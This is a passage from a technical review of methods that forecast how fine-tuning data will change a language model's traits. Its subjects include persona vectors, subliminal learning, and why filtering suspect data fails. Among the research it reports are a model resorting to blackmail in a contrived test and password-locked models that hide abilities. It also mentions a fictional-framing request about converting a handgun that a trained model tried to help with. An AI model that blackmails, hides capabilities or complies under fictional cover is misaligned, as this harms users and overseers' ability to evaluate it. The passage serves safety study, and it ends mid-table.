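*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects this score to influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. An influence function multiplies gradients by a large matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. The paper replaces this matrix with the identity, along with a second matrix that links the training example to the test question. The simplified expression measures how much the loss gradient on the training example points along v. The paper then approximates that gradient with the gap between the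 training answer and the model's own answer. These simplifications are drastic, so the derivation makes the score plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

### How well it predicted trait scores

Anthropic built various datasets that induced the three traits. One contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and training on it made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Anthropic reports that the projection difference, calculated before training, was a good predictor of which datasets would induce which traits.

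A second test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with language models. Anthropic scored examples by projection difference and fine-tuned models on high-scoring, low-scoring or randomly chosen ones. The high-scoring examples increased the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring examples usually had the reverse effect. This held even after a language model removed every example that openly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring examples would have been hard to spot by reading. For example, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

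These forecasts rank datasets but don't predict how strong the trait will be. To convert a projection difference into an expected trait score, a developer would have to fine-tune the same model on several other datasets and fit a line to the results. A positive difference alone doesn't prove that the trait will increase, because the vector may contain a general component that almost any training data would share.

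Kowal and colleagues independently tested the projection difference on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the examples in four datasets, each half benign and half bad, by their expected contribution to a trait, then retrained the models without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples. The projection difference beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. It was less reliable than influence functions on mathematical mistakes, where nothing in the text looks evil. Developers most need forecasts for this kind of data, because a human reader would find nothing wrong with its tone.

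The projection difference is much faster to compute, however. It took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, which also require a computationally intensive preparatory step. Projecting the training answers without subtracting the projection of the model's own answers took only 57 seconds, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

### Persona vectors in base models

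Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether persona vectors exist before post-training. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different rates. The "evil" vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the "humorous" vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

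Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The early vectors steered the base checkpoints too, unlike the backtracking direction in Llama, which affected only the trained model. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, a second open model, but "evil" vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

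A base model can therefore supply the vector, but it is less clear whether it can forecast the effects of training equally well, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering and not the prediction of training. Calculating the projection difference also requires the model's own answers for comparison. If a base model doesn't answer the question, the difference would mostly measure the change from continuing text to answering as an assistant. A prompt with example answers, such as URIAL, could reduce this problem.

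Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2-7B, on a public set of conversations. The model's "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data with the lowest projections limited the rise to 0.8, without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. This is encouraging, but even the full rise was less than two points.

### Using the dataset as a steering vector

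Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that needs no contrasting answers. They run the starting model over the training examples, record the activations at each example's last token, and average them to get a vector h for each layer. They then ask the model test questions while adding h to its activations a:

ã = a + α·h

The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and α sets the strength. Some of the datasets were built to make a model favour a particular animal, place or politician, then screened to remove any visible connection to it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, when asked to judge the data, detected the bias. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

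| Behaviour | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Favours the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Favours Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Favours New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions with safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
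| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The method got the direction right in seven of the eight cases, but so would a forecaster who always predicted an increase. On the four safety datasets, its forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, and predicting no change would have been off by 4.2. Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a forecaster couldn't do without knowing the outcome. The choice of α matters, since at a strength of 3 the model often produced nonsense.

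Two other results are better evidence that the activations contain some information about the bias. Data without a planted bias shifted the model's preferences much less. Wang and colleagues also converted the activations at each position into probabilities for output words. In the data biased towards New York City, the city's name became more probable than in normal data as the model read further into each example.

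The forecast for New York City was wrong partly because most of the fall in the preference came from fine-tuning in general, an effect that adding an average activation doesn't reproduce. Training on the normal data also nearly eliminated the preference, reducing it to 0.8%.

On one GPU, a forecast took between 449 and 708 seconds, or 10% to 27% of the time needed to fine-tune with low-rank adapters. Four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to forecast an increase. But every example in that dataset carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues didn't test mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which are more common in practice.

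The method also requires the forecaster to know what to ask. The preference for pandas shows up when someone asks the model for its favourite animal, and a developer with no reason to suspect such a preference would probably never ask.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The transfer occurred only when both models had the same base model.

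A short calculation suggests why a shared origin matters. Let the student start with weights θ and the teacher have weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

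Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the weights that also produce the love of owls. A student that started from different weights would use them for different purposes, so Δ would mean nothing to it.

The argument covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the trait. In many experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and gets its preference from a prompt. The argument applies to these experiments only if a small change to the weights would have a similar effect to the prompt.

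*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other explanations that concern individual tokens. One is that tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more probable also makes "owl" more probable. The other is that the trait passes through the few tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect.

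Nief and colleagues found that the transfer is fragile. They trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher told to love a certain animal. In the wolf experiment, the student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% of answers with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles at rank 64, while preferences for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

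The system prompt, the text that tells a model what it is, mattered just as much. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

The same dataset and starting model give opposite results at different ranks, so a forecast that uses only those two can't predict the result. It is also unclear how widely the "artifact" explanation applies. OpenAI's models reliably show subliminal learning when researchers fine-tune them through its online service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains them.

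### Why removing suspect examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) found in 2026 that deleting the examples a score identifies as responsible for a trait often doesn't prevent the trait. It studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test.

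Researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a model without these habits, and trained the Gemini base model on different teachers' answers to them. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on the answers Olmo had learned from. Its distress depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

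They then looked at the 734 prompts for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts about the date, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, replacing the answers to 540 prompts that involved roleplay removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

The difference makes sense if the model can still infer the habit from the remaining answers. Deleting an example removes evidence for the habit without adding any against it, whereas replacing the answer adds a counterexample. Lovering and colleagues' classifiers also often needed counterexamples before they stopped using a shortcut.

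Google DeepMind argues that subliminal learning isn't the cause here, because the teacher and student started from different weights. Students also doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' rates.

In another 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 varied examples, then used four scoring methods to find the examples most responsible for several assistant-like habits. Removing the top 10% or 25% was generally no better than removing examples at random, although refusal was easier to remove. The same methods worked much better when the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Removing the half that a probe ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%, while random removal reduced them only to 13.9%. Filtering can therefore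 work when a distinct block of data causes the behavior, but it can fail when the cause is spread across most of the dataset. Training on coding examples alone also brought out many of the assistant-like habits, so the model may have learned them before fine-tuning began.

### Predicting many values at once

A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for could measure many and rank them. In 2026, researchers tried this with 265 values, such as intellectual property rights and goal orientation. For each dataset, they predicted which values a model would express more after training and which it would express less, then compared the predicted and actual rankings. They called their results "somewhat inconclusive".

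Most of the predictions were better than chance, and 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as the whole. But many values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a method could do well by predicting only that tendency. The predictions also didn't indicate how large the changes would be.

For supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method using text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model) generally predicted changes in character better than the starting model's activations did. Activations predicted better on narrow data. For example, training on buggy code weakened some safety-related values, but the embeddings represented the examples as ordinary programming and were not useful for predicting this change.

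### Predicting spread from the trained subject

It is also possible to predict how far a trait will spread without looking at activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

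Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions is predicted to give them to 50% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted home-repair rate is about 31%.

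For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different families, with different learning rates and adapter ranks. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the results for the fifth. Across these tests, the line explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. The method requires a finished run and the rate in the trained subject, so it can't make forecasts from the starting model. But it would let a developer estimate the spread to other subjects without testing each one.

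Training only three consecutive layers changed the line for unsafe answers, and the behaviour generally spread less, for a given rate in the trained subject, when those layers were later in the model. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering with a direction for unsafe advice had the greatest effect in the middle layers, whereas the slope β from training fell almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Knowing which layer is best for steering a trait therefore doesn't let a developer predict how widely the trait will spread if training changes that layer.

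## Forecasting the effects of a preference dataset

A persona vector can forecast a change only in a trait that someone has named, and models learn some behaviours from preference data that are too odd for anyone to think of in advance. For example, one widely used dataset contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred responses write the story, and the rejected ones refuse. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues propose a way to find such patterns before training, without having to name a behaviour first.

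Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The non-profit institute Ai2 used Dolci to train Olmo 3. According to Ai2 (2026), the study depended on access to the individual answers, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes, all of which Ai2 publishes. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2.15 million of Ai2's instruction examples, made their forecasts from that checkpoint, and then trained it on Dolci with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

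### From pairs of answers to forecasts

The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the starting checkpoint's activations. Many of its about 65,000 features are too narrow to describe a behaviour, so Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to activate together. This gives 814 clusters, one of which covers discussion of Judaism and Christianity.

They run the SAE on both answers in each pair and count a feature as active if it fires on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. For each cluster, they then calculate

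u = (features active in chosen answer − features active in rejected answer) / features in cluster

If a cluster has ten features, of which five are active in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, u is 0.3.

Next, they sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which clusters are active in either answer. The sorting ignores the preference labels, so pairs about violence can end up together whether the chosen answer refuses or complies. If it used the labels, the topics would already contain the difference that the method is trying to detect. The forecast for a topic and a cluster is

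Δ = (average u for pairs in the topic) − (average u for all other pairs)

The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers may generally be longer, which can make more features count as active regardless of topic. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues recalculate Δ on each half of the data and discard the forecast if the two signs differ.

Here is an invented example for a cluster that represents web links:

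| Topic | Average u in topic | Average u elsewhere | Δ | Δ in each half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support services | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28, 0.22 | Keep |
| Cooking | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04, −0.02 | Discard |
| Poetry | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05, −0.03 | Keep |

The first row is a forecast that the model will learn to add links when people ask about support services. In the poetry row, Δ is negative even though the chosen answers contain slightly more links than the rejected ones, because the preference for links is weaker there than elsewhere. A negative Δ therefore doesn't always mean that a behaviour will become rarer.

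Checking the signs is a lenient test because, among the 416,768 combinations of topic and cluster, about half of those with no real effect would pass by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rank the remaining forecasts by the smaller of the effects in the two halves. Goodfire also warns users of its public viewer for the Dolci results not to read the significance scores as literal p-values.

A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups features that activate on similar prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate a group most strongly, and compares those pairs with the rest. This produces conditional forecasts, for example that the model will flatter users more when they ask about speculative physics. The condition matters because a count over the whole dataset might show that raters prefer refusals, but not whether the refused requests are dangerous or harmless.

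### How well the forecasts matched

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and used the SAE to measure how much each cluster's activity had changed. The version that starts from response features accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), and the version that starts from prompts accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58).

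Prompt clusters are harder to forecast because many cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that so few pairs may not change the model noticeably. With batches of 128 pairs, which they used in some runs, such a cluster would contribute about one pair every eight batches, and the other pairs could pull the model's answers in a different direction. The forecast is also noisier, since an average over 260 pairs has about ten times the sampling error of an average over 26,000.

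The most serious problem the method found in Dolci was a set of pairs whose chosen answers comply with harmful requests. Many of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. After DPO, the share of harmful answers on standard safety tests rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. In one example, a user claimed to be writing a thriller and asked how a character might make a handgun fully automatic. The starting checkpoint refused, but the DPO model tried to help.

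*Where do LLM values come from?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) provides independent evidence for this loss of safety. It measured the values that Olmo 3 7B expressed after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions made the model safer, and DPO then made it less safe.

Starting from prompts, Bhalla and colleagues also found four narrower behaviours and tested each on 100 prompts. The last column shows the best result from their attempts to prevent each behaviour.

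| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Features of the pond stories, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Recognising a test dataset from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The physics result shows why conditional forecasts are useful. DPO barely changed the model's score on a broad set of sycophancy tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the flattery. Goodfire's own summary of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the team had expected sycophancy to rise in general.

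All four behaviours increased as predicted, but the researchers chose them from a long list because they looked interesting or alarming. The researchers don't report how many other specific forecasts they checked or how many of those failed. The examples show that the method can find real problems, but a developer would also need to know how many of its warnings are false alarms.

### Preventing a predicted behaviour

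Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop the model from learning an unwanted behaviour. The simplest is to filter the data, removing either whole pairs or just the relevant words. Inoculation prompting adds, during training, an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction, which makes it less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. Steering during training works similarly, but adds the behaviour's direction to the model's activations.

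The fourth method, reward shaping, changes the loss. To protect refusals, the researchers first computed a refusal direction by comparing the starting checkpoint's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then gave each answer a score s for how strongly its activations point in that direction, and trained with

loss = −log σ(margin + λ·(s_chosen − s_rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin is the usual DPO measure of how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer, and is zero at the start of training. A pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 minus the value of σ, which in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 for every pair.

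Suppose λ is −2 and the rejected answer refuses, scoring one unit higher than the chosen answer. The extra term is then +2, and the pull falls to 0.12. If the chosen answer refuses instead, the extra term is −2 and the pull rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that favour compliance and more from pairs that favour refusal. Filtering can remove the pairs that favour compliance, but it can't make the model learn more from the pairs that favour refusal.

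The table shows the average share of harmful answers for four models. The 70B model was trained on an older Ai2 preference dataset, and the others on Dolci.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Removing 5% of pairs | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

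General accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. The main drawback was that models refused more harmless requests. Llama complied with 88.8% of these before DPO, 98.8% after ordinary DPO, 96.0% after filtering and 84.4% after reward shaping, so reward shaping erased all of DPO's improvement. For the two small models, Bhalla and colleagues report the best of several settings, which makes the results look somewhat better than a developer should expect. But they used a single setting of each method for the larger models, and reward shaping worked well there too.

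Steering was less reliable. When the researchers tried to strengthen refusals by steering on the chosen answers, the refusal direction became less effective at controlling the trained model. They suspect that the model learned to bypass the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, so they dropped it from those experiments.

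The narrower behaviours were much harder to prevent. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it undid just 15% of the increase. It came from a text search that removed every pair with a link in the chosen answer, 3.75% of the dataset. A keyword search gave the best result for the pond stories, so the most successful method for each of these behaviours used no model internals.

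DPO without the whole cluster of pond stories produced a slightly higher score than ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had probably begun to learn the habit before DPO. Other preference pairs that reward creative compliance could then have strengthened it. Google DeepMind's filters similarly failed when the remaining examples supported the unwanted habit.

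Related behaviours are also difficult to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emojis as well. Interventions based on single SAE features had smaller side effects but reduced the targeted formatting less.

Reward shaping can also strengthen a wanted trait. Making the model more playful lowered its general accuracy by 0.3 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the strength of the shaping. Making it more poetic lowered accuracy by less than one point at every strength, because the researchers applied the extra term only to the 2.4% of pairs that involved creative writing.

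### Does the forecast need the model's internals?

Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a commercial product. The company claims that the method has an important advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because the SAE directly measures what training will teach, while a language model's reading gives only a guess. Bhalla and colleagues don't test this claim, since they don't compare their forecasts with any made without model internals.

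A simpler method might also forecast well. DPO trains the model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, and the main test used prompts from the same dataset, so the model's answers to those prompts will probably come to resemble the chosen ones. A researcher could use a language model to label the subjects and style of the chosen and rejected answers, then subtract the counts in the same way. Another control would be to repeat the analysis with an SAE from an unrelated model. If the forecasts were equally accurate, most of the information would have to come from the text rather than the particular model.

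The method may also have predicted fewer separate things than the R² of 0.9 suggests. A single change, such as longer answers, heavier formatting or more willingness to comply, could affect many clusters at once. Refusal caused the same problem in Sun and colleagues' predictions of 265 values.

These forecasts come from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, although Goodfire's viewer describes the features as coming from a base model. Some of the concepts the SAE detects may come from that fine-tuning.

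The most direct evidence for using internals comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that activations beat text embeddings for DPO, although embeddings were generally better for supervised fine-tuning. They didn't compare either with a language model's description of the data, which might be a stronger baseline than embeddings.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compares a probe with a language model judge for ranking preference data. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri used the probe to rank the 378,000 training pairs by their similarity to this change, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. This reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the pairs that the judge ranked highest. Ranking the data cost about $30 with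 the probe and $500 with the judge.

The comparison favours the probe, because Xiao and Aranguri built it from examples of the exact behaviour, while the judge scored only toxicity. The judge still did better than the probe when they removed the fewest pairs. The probe also can't make forecasts, because building it requires answers from the model after DPO.

The difference between chosen and rejected answers also sometimes predicts the wrong outcome. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on a preference dataset in which the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. The forecasts from Dolci could fail in the same way, because Δ doesn't take the model's own answers into account.

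In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on a sample of its preference data, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The differences between the answers were equally large in both runs, but the swapped data changed the model's values more, and in a more predictable direction. Making Olmo safer was easier than reversing its existing safety training.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that the starting model mattered when they planted artificial habits, such as bringing up goblins in unrelated answers. Rewriting 5% of the preference pairs wasn't enough to teach a habit unless they also used harsher training settings, which damaged the model's other abilities. So they first planted the habit in 5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples, so that the model already showed it before DPO. A forecast could account for this by comparing both answers in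 each pair with the answer the model gives before DPO. That requires sampling from the model, but not necessarily examining its activations.

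## How durable refusals and suppressed abilities are

Training on Dolci weakened refusals that supervised fine-tuning had taught only one stage earlier, so a behaviour that is easy to teach may be just as easy to lose. Similarly, a little more training may bring back abilities that earlier training was supposed to remove.

### Base models already refuse

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave base models harmful requests in a simple user-and-assistant format. The base models refused 48% of them, and chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

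Going from 48% to 90% raises the odds of refusal about tenfold. Under the reward formula, the reward in the earlier example, with β = 0.2, raised the odds of a behaviour 148-fold. Sampling alone would therefore have been enough to predict that refusal is easy to teach.

Evidence from model internals supports this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 chat models depended on one direction in the model's activations. Kissane and colleagues found that the same direction controls refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where steering with a vector from the chat model could make the base model refuse or stop it from refusing. In Llama, by contrast, only the trained model responded to the backtracking direction.

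However, these base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Web text collected since late 2022 contains ChatGPT's refusals, and it is unclear what text Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were pretrained on. The evidence from LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data is older, pointed the other way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers adds that Pythia 12B, also trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often clumsily. Models therefore seem to learn some refusal from ordinary text, but how often a forecaster sees it depends heavily on the prompt.

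### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). On harmful requests, the two versions' predictions differed mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to about 69% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to about 5%.

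Training can thus make a model much safer just by changing how its answers begin, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has started. This change takes little training, but it is shallow. If an answer doesn't begin with a refusal, the model has had little training to stop later.

Qi and colleagues tried to make the training deeper by adding examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When given the start of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it about half the time before this training and less than 5% of the time afterwards. It also lost less of its safety when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on openly harmful data could still break its refusals. In a separate experiment, they limited how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens, which preserved much more of the original safety training.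 This supports their explanation, because protecting only the opening would have helped little if the safety lay elsewhere.

### Drifting back to pretrained behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji and colleagues argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data. In their theory, further training worsens the model's fit to each dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast.

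Their experiments are consistent with this account. Training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint was easier than training it towards a later one. Models trained more towards a behaviour also lost it faster at first when trained against it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Elasticity gives a coarse forecast that needs only the sizes of the datasets. It implies that alignment will usually fade before pretrained knowledge does, but it doesn't predict which new dataset will weaken alignment. Models also don't always return to their base version's behaviour, as the Qwen model trained on insecure code showed.

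Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to identify the damaging datasets. They start from the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sharply a model's probabilities for safe answers respond to small changes in its weights. For a weight change Δ, the overlap score is

overlap = ΔᵀFΔ

Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 1. Changing the first by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the score, as much as changing the second by 1.

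They also prove results about how fast the damage grows. If fine-tuning moves the weights in a sensitive direction from the start, the damage initially grows with the square of training time, so doubling the time quadruples it. If the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards them. The damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. At fourth-power growth, doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. Safety could therefore seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

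To test the score, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on seven datasets. For five of those datasets, the table shows how harmful a judge model rated the models' answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
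| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Instructions selected as risky | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. It failed on the selected instructions, where a developer most needs a warning because the data looks harmless. School mathematics also scored low, although training on it made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. With low-rank adapters, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness.

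The score depends on Δ, the weight change that training produced, so it can warn a developer before any safety test, but only after the training run. Another quantity in the theory, the strength of the bending, could in principle be measured before training, but Springer and colleagues say that the curvature calculation it needs still requires too much computation.

Even if the starting model clearly represents harmful requests, its refusals may not last. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning leaves the safety representation intact but disrupts the late feed-forward layers that determine whether the representation leads to a refusal. A probe could therefore recognise harmful requests equally well before and after fine-tuning, even if the model had stopped refusing them.

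### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers can study the recovery of a suppressed ability more easily when they have suppressed it themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the full ability without the password. They knew how well the model could perform because the password still worked.

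A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one locked skill also restored others, even some locked with different passwords. Presumably the training weakened a general tendency to imitate a poor model, since demonstrations of one skill contain little information about another.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Reinforcement learning often worked but sometimes failed, probably because some locked models almost never gave a good answer to reinforce. This matters for evaluating advanced models, because humans may be unable to demonstrate an ability that exceeds their own.

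Quick recovery is evidence that an ability was already present, for the same reason that a short program is. But a model may also learn an easy task quickly for the first time, so the speed of recovery should be compared with how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it.

Slow recovery is weaker evidence, because a hidden ability can also recover slowly if the demonstrations are poor, successes are too rare, or the training settings are wrong. Suppose half of the tested abilities are hidden and half are absent, and 5% of the absent ones appear quickly through ordinary learning. If the training method quickly revives 40% of the hidden ones, an ability that recovers quickly has an 89% chance of having been hidden, and one that recovers slowly still has a 39% chance. If the method quickly revives 95% of hidden abilities, the chance after a slow recovery falls to 5%. Interpreting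 slow recovery therefore requires knowing how reliably the method revives hidden abilities, and researchers rarely know this for abilities they didn't hide themselves.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear only to hide the knowledge. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes their evidence. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

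Some methods behaved like a backdoor that disrupted the model's calculations when the input was cybersecurity text. Others let the model compute the answer but suppressed it near the output. In some models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested which measurements can distinguish hidden facts from absent ones. He taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then made them forget 48 of those people. For comparison, he trained one set of models that never learned about the 48, and another whose lower layers he froze during unlearning so that the facts had to remain there. A probe could distinguish these two sets, but asking the models questions could not.

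He then applied the same measurements to two common unlearning methods. NPO trains a model to make the unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model, and RMU pushes the activations for unwanted material towards a random direction. The table shows how often a fact from each model scores higher than one from a model that never learned it. A value of 0.5 means the measurement doesn't distinguish the two models. The figures are for Qwen3-0.6B, except the first relearning range, which also covers GPT-2.

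| Measurement | Facts hidden in frozen layers | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
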